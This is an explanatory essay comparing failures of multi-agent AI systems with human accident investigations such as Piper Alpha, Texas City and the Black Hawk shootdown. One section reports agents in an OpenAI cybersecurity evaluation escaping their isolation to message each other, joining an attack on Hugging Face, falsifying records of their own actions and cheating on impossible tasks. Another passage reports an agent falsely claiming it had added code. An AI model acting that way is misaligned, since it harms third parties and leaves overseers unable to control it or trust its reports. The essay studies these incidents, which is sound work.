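On 10 March 1989, an Air Ontario jet took off from Dryden, Ontario, with snow on its wings and crashed, killing 24 of the 69 people on board. The captain had not had the wings de-iced. The commission of inquiry under Justice Virgil Moshansky investigated why, rather than stopping there and blaming him. The unit that restarts the engines was out of order, and Dryden had no ground equipment that could do the job, so the captain had to leave an engine running. The airline's instructions ruled out de-icing with an engine running, yet it had sent the aircraft to Dryden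 with the unit broken. The commission also criticized how the airline had introduced this type of aircraft and how the regulator had supervised the airline.

The psychologist James Reason supplied the usual terms for this in *Human Error* (1990) and later work. An active failure is a mistake by someone doing the work directly, such as the captain, and has an almost immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or regulators created earlier. It may do no harm for years, until it combines with an active failure. Reason pictured an organization's defenses as slices of cheese with holes in them, and an accident as what happens when the holes line up. On this view, replacing the captain would have left most of the weaknesses at Dryden in place.

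In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents should be understood as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of events. Regulators, managers and operators must each keep the level below them within safe limits, which requires accurate information about what is happening there. Investigators using this model ask what each controller was supposed to prevent, what they believed at the time, what feedback they received, and why their action seemed right. The model can explain accidents in which every part worked as designed.

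The shopkeeper's program is such a case. The coder followed the plan, and the tester checked the program against that plan. Reason's approach would trace the failure to the developer's decision not to forward the original request, and Leveson's would trace it to the missing channel between the tester and anyone who knew the date format. Who&When allows neither answer, because the cause has to be one agent at one step. MAST's design category comes closer, but MAST's annotators still start from the trace, which rarely shows what the developer was thinking.

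### Hindsight, stopping points and expectations

Investigators know the outcome of a failure, and this changes how they judge the people involved. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to assess cases in which a patient had been harmed. Some read that the injury was temporary, while others read an otherwise identical case in which it was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points.

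The experts who labelled Who&When also knew that every run had failed, so they may have mistaken ordinary choices for blunders. A full trace reduces this risk somewhat, because the investigator can check whether a choice was sensible given what was in the agent's context.

Looking further back doesn't settle where to stop, because every cause has causes of its own, as Jens Rasmussen pointed out in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990). In practice, analysts stop when they reach something familiar that they know how to fix, or when they run out of information. A lawyer who wants to assign blame may stop at a person who could have acted differently, and an engineer may stop at a part that could be redesigned. Zhang and colleagues' rule of taking the earliest decisive error has the same problem, because it can go back no further than the beginning of the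 log and so leaves out the developer's earlier choices.

Investigators also tend to find what their method is designed to look for. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel argued this in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), after examining eight accident investigation manuals. Every manual assumed some model of how accidents happen, and that model shaped which causes investigators reported. A catalogue of agent failures similarly shapes which failures annotators report. High agreement among MAST's annotators therefore does not show that its definitions identify causes, or that the list includes every important kind of failure.

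### An investigation inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that it meant to keep apart. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes an early on-site investigation of an accident in which the participants were agents.

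The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days, but invited them back to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

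Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), too long for the three investigators to read. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5% of the agents under investigation. These assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make a deceptive act sound harmless. METR found no case of an assistant lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

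In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. But the automated search had missed some cases they already knew of, and a successful falsification might leave no sign in the transcript. To check for missing records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. That is good coverage, but it is little evidence that each transcript is accurate.

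METR did look beyond the agents' own decisions. The evaluation's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs could not be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also started tens of thousands of agents at once, some with large enough budgets to run for days. Reason would have called these latent conditions. Others lay outside the seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on, including how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. Rasmussen's stopping point was therefore set partly by that agreement.

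The investigators also could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers. For those agents, they could not follow Pakhomov and Nijkamp's recommendation to re-run an agent with one thing changed.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes under powers that Congress has given it.

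| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Access | By invitation, for six days | By law, often for a year or more |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, within dates that OpenAI chose | The NTSB decides |
| Records | Data that OpenAI supplied, some of it on request | The NTSB can inspect and copy records, and can subpoena them |
| Witnesses | Researchers who were willing to talk | The NTSB can compel testimony |
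| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The NTSB decides, within legal limits on matters such as trade secrets |

The NTSB relies on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline to help interpret the evidence. OpenAI gave METR much more than it had first planned to, and METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings, but says that it did not want to discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry doesn't have to consider whether companies will let investigators in.

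## What gets lost when work is handed from one agent to another?

The shopkeeper's program failed because a remark about dates did not reach the coder. A fact can also reach the right agent but not affect its work. A handoff can fail in at least four ways, and they need different fixes. For example, a more detailed message won't help if the receiving agent ignores it.

### Four ways to lose a fact

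| Mechanism | What happens | Closest MAST mode |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The sender has the fact and leaves it out of the message | Information withholding |
| Compression | An agent or program shortens the record, and the fact drops out | Loss of conversation history |
| Disregard | The fact arrives, but the receiver does not use it | Ignored other agent's input |
| Not asking | The receiver could see that something is missing or unclear, but goes ahead | Fail to ask for clarification |

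MAST's annotators labelled similar omissions in different ways. In HyperAgent, a Navigator agent searches the code and reports to a Planner. While working on a bug in a plotting library, the Navigator identified a possible fix but sent the Planner only the code it had found. Cemri and colleagues labelled this as withholding, and also as stepping outside the role, because nobody had asked the Navigator for a fix. In another run, the Navigator worked out both the cause of a bug and a repair, but again sent only the relevant code. The Planner then set out to investigate the question the Navigator had just answered. Cemri and colleagues labelled this case as reasoning-action mismatch. MAST's count of withholding therefore misses some omissions, which is another reason to doubt its share of under 1%.

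MAST has no failure mode for a poor summary, so its mode for lost history only roughly matches compression. In one example, a HyperAgent agent found that a software library was missing and rewrote its test to work without it, but later told the Planner that the library still had to be installed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* argues that such losses are to be expected, because when a record outgrows the model's context, part of it must be dropped, and the model may not keep what a person would consider important. Standard designs also have no step in which the receiver confirms what the sender meant. These are premises of the paper's theory, and the paper doesn't measure how often they cause failures.

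One of MAST's examples of disregard is a school mathematics problem about a painter who has 12 rooms to paint, needs seven hours for each, and has finished five. One agent answered that 14 hours of work remained. It then read another agent's correct answer, 49, and confirmed that the figure should be 49, but it also reported a nonexistent calculation error and delivered 14.

In the failed AppWorld logins, one agent left out information and the other did not ask for it. The supervisor had the user's contact details and passwords but not the app's documentation, so only the phone agent could see that the username had to be a phone number rather than an email address. The developers had told the app agents to ask the supervisor for clarification whenever they needed it, and the phone agent did ask for the right credentials. But it did not mention the username requirement, which the supervisor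 needed in order to answer, and the supervisor did not ask about it.

Failures on the receiving side may be more common than omissions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found poor information sharing in 29 traces. In 156, agents ignored good evidence or accepted weak reasoning without challenging it, and in 98 they interpreted the task or its terms differently. But the count of 29 is probably too low, because an omitted message isn't visible in a trace the way an ignored one is. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a communication error can be imperceptible because an agent did not contact another when it should have.

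### How much a message can carry

Information theory sets a limit on what a handoff can achieve. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the sender's context, and M the message the sender writes from it. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the receiver has only M, the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

The message M can't contain more information about the answer than the sender's context C does. Tran and Kiela (2026) explain in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that an agent with C could write the same message and then do whatever the receiver does, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M.

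Suppose the coder would otherwise think day-first and month-first dates equally likely. That is one bit of uncertainty, as much as in a fair coin toss. The shopkeeper's message removes all of it. The plan removes none, because the planner would have written the same plan for either format, and even a more capable coder could not work out the format from the plan alone. The handoff has lost I(Y; C) − I(Y; M), which here is one bit.

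Small losses compound over a chain of handoffs. If a constraint survives each handoff with probability p, and nobody restores it once it is lost, it survives n handoffs with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, the probability is 0.77 after five handoffs and 0.60 after ten. If losses were independent, a task with ten such constraints would keep all of them through five handoffs only about 8% of the time.

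The 0.95 figure is hypothetical. Real losses are unlikely to be independent, since a planner that writes very short plans may drop several constraints at once. In that case, the chance of keeping every constraint would be higher than 8%, but runs that lost any would lose more of them on average.

### When a shorter message is better

The inequality applies only when the receiver has nothing but the message. A coder that can open the shopkeeper's sales file may find a sale dated 25/04, which shows that the day comes first even if the plan left out the format. Forwarding the shopkeeper's own words would also work. *PACE* (2026) adds that the argument against teams loses its force when a task requires separate contexts or outside tools. In those cases, no single agent had all the information to begin with.

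The inequality also concerns only what information is available, not how well a model uses it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that Tran and Kiela's comparison assumes an agent uses a long context as well as a short one. Real models often use long contexts less well. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) describes single agents becoming unreliable as their contexts degrade, a problem known as context rot. Some developers have smaller models read the raw material and pass on what a larger model will work from. When Tran and Kiela masked or replaced parts of the context, teams did better than the single agent once the corruption was heavy.

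A summary can therefore lose information and still improve the result, if most of what it omits would only have distracted the receiver. In the controlled tasks of *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), agents sometimes had trouble using complete messages, while one compact message could work as well as a series of questions and answers. The tasks were synthetic, so it is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary work.

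A useful handoff is short and contains what the receiver needs. To write one, the sender must have some idea of what the receiver already knows.

### Knowing what a colleague knows

Cemri and colleagues suspect that agents are bad at working out what other agents need to know. They attribute many coordination failures to this problem, which they call a collapse of "theory of mind". They argue that standard message formats would not fix it, because the failures occurred even between agents in the same system that wrote to each other in plain language.

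Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, tried to turn these failures into a test. They searched MAST traces with at least one coordination failure for cases in which one agent had acted without accounting for what another knew, believed or was supposed to do. The trace also had to show what the better action would have been, and the case had to yield a clear question and answer. In one case, the Spotify agent asked for an access token, a temporary code that a service issues after a login, and the supervisor looked up the account passwords instead. The test question is what the Spotify agent needs and what the supervisor should therefore provide.

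Only 39 of the 242 traces they assessed, or 16%, met all the conditions. This is not a usable estimate of how often poor theory of mind explains coordination failures, because the share depends so heavily on the source of the traces. Among MetaGPT runs on GPT-4o, 28 of 53 qualified. Many of the unsuitable traces were too repetitive or confused to show what either agent knew. Ishfaq and Melo had also set aside 258 mathematics traces in advance, because the second "agent" in those was a program that only ran code.

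*ToMAS* doesn't yet show how well agents model their colleagues, either. Ishfaq and Melo used the 39 questions to train a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but they set the learning rate so low that its weights hardly changed. It passed the same 2 of 28 new questions before and after training. The scoring measured only how much an answer's wording overlapped with a reference answer, and the model passed those two questions because its phrasing was similar to the reference.

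The better evidence comes from earlier tests that Ishfaq and Melo summarize. In one set of tests, models correctly answered over 80% of questions about a shared environment but under 40% of questions about what a partner knew. In another, leading models could report a partner's beliefs but scored zero on hard tasks that required acting on them. Those tests used games and simulated households. If the result also holds for working teams, an agent could correctly say that the coder hasn't seen the shopkeeper's message and still send a plan that leaves out the date format.

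### Asking instead of guessing

A receiver can make up for a poor message by asking about it. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They began with tasks that at least two of three models could complete, then damaged the instructions by obscuring the goal, adding a false assumption, removing or muddling a necessary value, or making the wording ambiguous. Another language model played a user who knew the real intention and could answer questions about it.

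In tasks that involved operating systems and databases, each kind of damage cut the success rate by an average of 41% to 50% when agents could not ask questions. Asking recovered part of the loss. For example, the success rate of the model Qwen3 fell from 92% to 45% when a value was missing or muddled, but rose to 68% when it could ask.

In tasks that used online services, asking questions made the results worse, by about 25 percentage points when the wording was ambiguous. Bao and colleagues found two causes besides overloaded contexts. Some agents that switched to conversation stopped following the strict format that the services required. Others responded to routine technical errors by consulting the user or giving up, when they could have tried again.

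Agents also often failed to ask when they should have. In over 70% of cases where an operating-system or database task contained a false assumption or a missing value, they took a high-risk action before asking. This is the closest controlled measurement of "fail to ask for clarification", although the agents worked with a simulated user rather than with one another.

The difference matters because a question helps only if it reaches someone who knows the answer, as the user in *DRIFT-BENCH* always did. In the shopkeeper's team, the tester could have asked the coder about the date format, but the coder would have confirmed that the month came first, and neither agent could write to the planner.

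### A question at every handoff

Another approach is to have a separate model monitor the handoffs and ask questions on the team's behalf. In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) first had annotators read 824 logs message by message. They found four kinds of error, which accounted for most of the failures. The last column of the table comes from later tests of their monitoring model, also called AgentAsk.

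| Error | What happens | Share of handoff errors | Resolved by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The message lacks a condition, a unit or a special case | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | Agents use a name or a pronoun for different things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Signal corruption | A wrong or malformed result passes on as if it were correct | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Capability gap | The work goes to an agent that is not suited to it | 6.8% | 49.5% |

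Only the data gap is literally a loss of information. In the largest group, signal corruption, the message arrived complete but was wrong. A question can also help here if it prompts the author to check a figure. It helps less when the agent cannot do the work at all, which may be why capability gaps have the lowest rate.

An error counted as "resolved" here if AgentAsk judged that no second question was needed, whether or not anyone confirmed that the error was gone. The mix of errors also differed in the later tests, where data gaps were the largest group at 36.8%.

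AgentAsk reads each message before the next agent acts on it and decides whether to ask a question, what to ask and whom. Lin and colleagues trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to do this, first on examples produced with a stronger model, then with rewards for questions that resolved the problem and penalties for asking too many. They added it to four existing team designs, with GPT-4o-mini doing the work, and tested them on five sets of short problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

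Average scores rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points when the small model asked the questions, and by 4.4 to 4.7 points when GPT-5 did. The paper's headline figure of 4.69% is GPT-5's best result. With one of the team designs, on a set of school mathematics problems, the small model added 8% to the running time and 5% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% and 34%.

The improvement does not seem to come mainly from adding a stronger model. On the same mathematics problems, the score rose by 1.4 points when GPT-4o-mini, the model already doing the work, also asked the questions, compared with 1.8 points when GPT-5 asked them. But a general instruction to check the work again might have produced some of the same gain without improving handoffs. The problems were also short enough for one agent to solve alone, so the benefit could be larger in teams whose members hold different information.

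### Piper Alpha: the valve that was not there

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990.

The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid separated from the gas. During the day, pump A was out of service for planned maintenance, which had not yet begun. In a separate job, contractors had removed its pressure safety valve for testing. They could not put the valve back that evening, so they left a metal plate over the opening and suspended the work until the next day.

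The contractors and the day-shift staff who had authorized the job knew that the valve was missing. This was also recorded on a permit to work, the form that authorized each maintenance job and recorded its state. But the pump had a separate permit, and neither permit referred to the other. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, not in the control room, and the place where the valve had been could not be seen from the pump.

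The night shift knew that pump A was down for maintenance that hadn't started, so they thought it was intact. When pump B stopped at about 9:45 p.m. and would not restart, they began returning pump A to service. Cullen concluded that condensate most probably escaped around the plate, which was not leak-tight, and exploded at about 10 p.m.

Cullen found that workers had not passed on news of the valve's removal at the shift handovers, and that the permit system had failed to make up for the omission. A worker's death on the same platform in September 1987 had already exposed faults in both the permits and the handovers. Many of those involved in the events of 6 July had died, so the inquiry had to infer some of what they knew from survivors' evidence.

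In principle, a night operator could have looked up the original permit to find what the handover left out, but the pump's permit contained nothing about the valve. Agent teams can have the same problem with a shared folder if nothing in the file an agent opens points it to the file it needs.

### Texas City: one line in the log

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. It happened during the restart of a unit in which a 170-foot tower separated lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The US Chemical Safety Board published its final report on the explosion in 2007.

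During the night, the lead operator had begun filling the unit from a small control room nearby. He filled the tower beyond the range of its level gauge, which covered only the bottom nine feet, then stopped the flow. He did not mark on the startup procedure which steps he had completed. He gave a brief account to the night operator in the central control room and left about an hour before the end of his shift.

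The day operator arrived at about 6 a.m. and found one line about the unit in the log: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the unit, and "raff" was raffinate, the liquid that the tower separated. The entry left out how full the tower was and which other equipment already contained liquid, and the only person who knew had gone home.

Shortly before 10 a.m., the day crew restarted the flow with the tower's outlet closed. Liquid ran in for more than three hours, until it overflowed and escaped through a vent stack. The vapor ignited at about 1:20 p.m.

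At a meeting that morning, supervisors also discussed holding off the startup because the storage tanks for the heavier product were thought to be full, but the operators running the unit were not told. The Board found that BP had no requirement for what operations staff should communicate at a shift change.

With a better log, the day operator could have known that the tower was already fuller than the procedure allowed. But the explosion might still have happened, because the crew would have relied on the same gauge. Early that afternoon, the gauge showed the level falling below nine feet when the liquid was about 158 feet high. The Board listed the poor handover as one of many causes, which also included the faulty instruments, tired operators and years of cost cutting.

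Piper Alpha is mainly a case of omission. The night shift did not ask about the valve, but they had no sign that anything was missing, like the coder who received a plan with no date format. Texas City shows compression, since a night's work was reduced to a single line. The next shift then did not ask how much "some raff" meant, though the question was obvious. The missing warning about the storage tanks was another omission. Neither accident was caused by disregard at the handover, since the crucial fact did not reach the people who needed it in either case.

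## What happens when it is unclear who is responsible for what?

At Piper Alpha and Texas City, the people who needed a crucial fact did not have it. A team can also fail when its members have the facts but are mistaken about whose job it is to act on them. This is usually called role confusion. The term covers four different problems, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Overstepping, overlaps, gaps and conflicts

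An agent oversteps when it acts outside its role. Suppose the tester finds a wrong total in the shopkeeper's program, rewrites the faulty line and approves the result. The fix may well be right, but no other agent has checked it.

An overlap occurs when two parties do the same job. If the coder and the tester each write a function for reading dates, one of them has wasted its time. If both functions end up in the program, one may read the day first and the other the month first.

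A gap is a job that nobody does because each party expects another to do it. The planner might leave the date format out of the plan because it expects the tester to try the program on the shopkeeper's own file, while the tester assumes the planner has settled the format. A strict rule against overstepping makes such gaps more likely, because an agent that notices the undone job has been told to leave other agents' work alone.

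In a conflict, two authorities give one agent incompatible instructions. For example, the planner tells the coder to round the totals to whole pounds, but the tester sends the program back because the pence are missing. Unless the developer has specified whose instructions take priority, the coder may follow the latest one.

Skill at avoiding one of these problems may not predict skill at avoiding the others. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests how well models plan for teams of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. It scored 897 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on allocating tasks, ordering them, keeping agents from using the same thing at once, and handing work over. Scores for the four abilities were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. These results cover only one model, and each task was designed to test only one of the abilities, so its scores for the other three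 may be less reliable.

### Disobeyed roles are rare in MAST's counts

In ChatDev, which simulates a software company, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the CEO agent had agreed. Cemri and colleagues give this as an example of a failure they call "disobey role specification". Only the role descriptions gave the CEO authority, and the software let either agent in a pair end the conversation by writing an agreed marker. The next phase received whatever the pair had settled by then, so ending a discussion early could have lasting effects. Cemri and colleagues later changed the workflow to give the CEO the final say, which helped raise ChatDev's success rate.

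Disobeyed roles account for only 1.5% of MAST's labels, but MAST has no separate failure mode for the other three kinds of role confusion. An overlap would probably be labelled as step repetition, the most common mode, because the second agent redoes a step the first has completed. A gap could be labelled as missing verification, stopping too early or failing to ask for clarification, depending on which job nobody did. An agent that obeyed one of two conflicting authorities might be labelled as ignoring the other's input.

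The shares of these modes can't be summed to measure role confusion, because the modes also include other failures. Step repetition includes an agent redoing its own work, and a tester can check carelessly even when the check is clearly assigned to it. To separate these cases, an annotator would have to record which agent was supposed to do each step and which one did it, and MAST's labels don't include this information.

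Overlaps were also unlikely in the systems in MAST's collection. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, which produced many of the traces, agents mostly work in a fixed order, so two agents seldom work on the same job at once. Teams whose agents work in parallel are a better place to look for overlaps.

### Two features in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave two coding agents separate copies of the same open-source software and asked each to add a different feature. Its 652 tasks come from 12 libraries in four programming languages. The features are small, with reference solutions that change about 52 lines on average, but the two usually affect the same part of the code. In 77% of the tasks, the two reference solutions conflict when combined without changes. The researchers checked that all the features written for a given version of a library could work together.

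Each agent saw only its own feature description and its own copy of the code. It could message its partner at any time, and the message appeared in the partner's context at the next step. When both had finished, the researchers merged the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences. The pair succeeded if the merged program passed the tests for both features. For comparison, the researchers also gave both features to a single agent.

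| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

These percentages come from the paper's detailed counts. Its headline figure for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 25%, and its abstract puts the average loss from working in pairs at 30%. The loss is larger in the combined counts for all five models, where pairs completed 558 tasks and single agents completed 1,039, a difference of 46%.

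In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. Success should fall somewhat if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If the features succeeded or failed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed rates are lower, so the larger teams probably had more trouble coordinating.

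Messaging did not help the pairs complete more tasks. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet GPT-5 pairs completed 27.9% of the tasks with or without them, and Claude pairs did slightly worse with them. Messages did reduce conflicts between edits. Edits conflicted in 29% of cases where the conversation opened with a plan, compared with 52% of the rest, and agents that avoided conflicts named more files and line numbers. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents could agree on where to edit but often neglected what the code should do.

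In one task, two agents had to add different options to the same function for grouping items in a list. They exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, and agreed on the lines to edit. To avoid a clash, the second agent also included the first agent's option in its own version, which made their work overlap. It reported that option with the wrong default setting. Neither agent had asked the other to confirm the setting, and nobody corrected it.

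To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent had explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if that work did not exist | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | Agents did not share plans or answer questions | 26% |

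Expectation failures tend to produce overlapping work. In one run, an agent warned its partner not to add a piece of code that it was already writing itself. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including that piece. The merge kept the partner's copy, which contained a mistake and failed the tests.

Commitment failures can leave work undone. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged program had no such check. Its partner had relied on the report and could not see the agent's copy of the code to verify it. Khatua and colleagues suspect that models struggle here because they are trained to distrust claims they cannot verify, but must rely on such claims in this setting. They have not tested this explanation, and it fits the expectation failures better than the commitment failures.

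In some successful runs, agents worked out who was responsible for what without being told how, though this was rare. Some divided the roles and each confirmed the division. Others gave each agent a specific range of lines, or proposed two complete plans for the partner to choose from. In all these cases, the agents replaced a vague intention with something definite that the partner could act on.

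The feature assignments were clear, but confusion arose over the code that both features needed, which belonged to neither agent. People also do worse when they split such work, but apparently by much less. In the October 2026 conference version, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers, working under the same constraints, solved nine in ten tasks where agents solved three in ten. They also found that pairs running on the best models failed about half the time even on tasks in which each agent could write its own feature when working alone, so weak coding cannot be the main explanation.

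### Newer models, and teams with a lead

Results with more recent models are mixed. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored published GPT-5.5 runs on all 652 tasks. One agent completed both features in 55.5% of cases and two equal agents did so in 50.5%, a gap of five percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. The newer model may not account for all of the improvement, because these pairs worked in a version of the benchmark that added git, a tool for sharing and combining code changes. With Claude Opus 4.6, on 47 tasks, one agent completed 26 and two equal agents completed 13.

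A team with a lead agent did better than either, completing 61.8% of the tasks with GPT-5.5. This suggests that giving one agent overall responsibility can help, but the team also shared a task list and notes, which may account for part of the gain.

Du and colleagues dispute 183 of the tasks because they think the tests demand something that the instructions leave unclear, omit or contradict. In one disputed task, the instructions for one feature required a copy of a read-only image to stay read-only, while those for the other required the copy to be writable. Du and colleagues audited the benchmark while testing their own system on it, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the order of the three arrangements was the same with and without the disputed tasks.

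Clearer roles help some models more than others. *TeamBench* (2026) enforces separate roles by running each agent in its own sealed environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 percentage points higher as a team than alone, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 2 points higher (37.8% against 35.6%), and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 4 points lower. Models that did badly alone often gained the most. The paper suggests that separate roles make up for a weak model's poor planning but give a stronger model more opportunities to fail.

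### Cursor's parallel coding agents

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, has tried much larger teams. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), it describes running many agents on one codebase, at first as equals. The agents used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim tasks. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without acquiring it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three, because most of them were waiting.

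Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This ended the waiting, but agents chose small, safe changes, and none of them took on the hard problems or made sure that a whole feature worked. Any agent could have done this work, but the setup didn't assign it to a particular one.

Cursor reports better results with planners and workers. Planners studied the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed its task without consulting other workers, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. According to Cursor, hundreds of workers ran at once with few conflicts, and one team wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor removed an additional agent that combined the workers' changes because it caused more delay than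 it prevented.

Cursor is reporting on technology it sells, and its report includes no controlled comparison of the two arrangements. A million lines of code is also a poor measure of success, and outside developers soon reported that the published browser code did not compile. Cursor's account of what went wrong among agents of equal status is more credible than its account of the later success, since it had little reason to exaggerate its early failures. Anthropic describes similar trouble in its research system, where agents given vague instructions duplicated one another's searches.

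Agents of equal rank that share a file also depend on one another to write in it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that had a shared store but no instruction to coordinate. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials, and those on GPT-5.4 mini in about half. More expensive models were not reliably better. In a replication, Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinated in all 50 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5, from a higher tier, did so in only 4. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote to the store, much less in whether they used what was there. A developer who gives a team a shared file should therefore check that the chosen model will write to it.

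### The Black Hawk shootdown

Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many occur where two controllers' areas of responsibility meet or overlap. When the areas meet, each controller may leave a job to the other. She cites a steel plant where a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. When the areas overlap, the controllers may give incompatible orders. In one study of the steel industry, 67% of incidents with material damage occurred in areas where different groups worked together, though these areas made up only a small part of the whole.

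On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. All four aircraft belonged to the same operation, which enforced a no-fly zone to protect the Kurdish population. An Air Force radar plane, an AWACS, was in the air to direct friendly aircraft and warn them about each other.

One controller on the AWACS was responsible for aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another for aircraft inside it. When the helicopters entered the zone, they should have switched to the second controller's radio frequency. But helicopters usually stayed on the first controller's frequency, and the first controller did not tell them to change. The fighters were on the second frequency, so the two groups could not hear each other. The helicopters were also transmitting an identification code meant for use outside the zone.

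As the helicopters flew among mountains, their radar signals faded, and the first controller eventually removed their symbol from the display. When the lead fighter pilot reported a radar contact, the second controller replied that the area was clear. The fighter pilots believed they were the first friendly aircraft in the zone that morning. They flew past the helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and fired.

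Several more senior officers on the AWACS could have intervened, but none did. Crew members later gave differing accounts of who, if anyone, had been responsible for the helicopters. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, compares the crew's inaction to experiments in which bystanders are less likely to help someone when others are present. With so many people able to act, each could assume someone else would.

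Snook attributes the radio problem to "practical drift", in which each group gradually adapts the written rules to its own daily work. The adaptations make sense locally and cause no trouble for months or years, while other groups still assume that everyone follows the original rules. Leaving the helicopters on the first frequency was harmless until fighters met them inside the zone.

Leveson puts more weight on the levels above the crew. The Army helicopters were poorly integrated into the Air Force's planning, and commanders had no effective way to notice that practice had departed from the rules. The two explanations are compatible, since drift is dangerous only if nobody detects it. In both accounts, the helicopters had flown where neither of two controllers took responsibility for them, and the extra layers of supervision did not correct this.

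An agent hierarchy could have the same gap. When a task passes from one lead agent's area to another's, the first lead might mark it as handed off while the second never adds it to its own list. Adding a third lead to watch the first two would help only if its instructions made it responsible for tasks being handed over.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation published its report in 2004.

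A controller in Zurich was directing both planes. Less than a minute before the collision, he noticed them converging at the same altitude and told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, an automatic warning system in the jet's cockpit told its crew to climb, while the matching system on the cargo plane told that crew to descend. The two systems coordinated by radio but sent nothing to the controller. He repeated his instruction. The jet's crew had noticed the contradiction but kept descending, and the cargo crew followed their warning system, so both planes descended.

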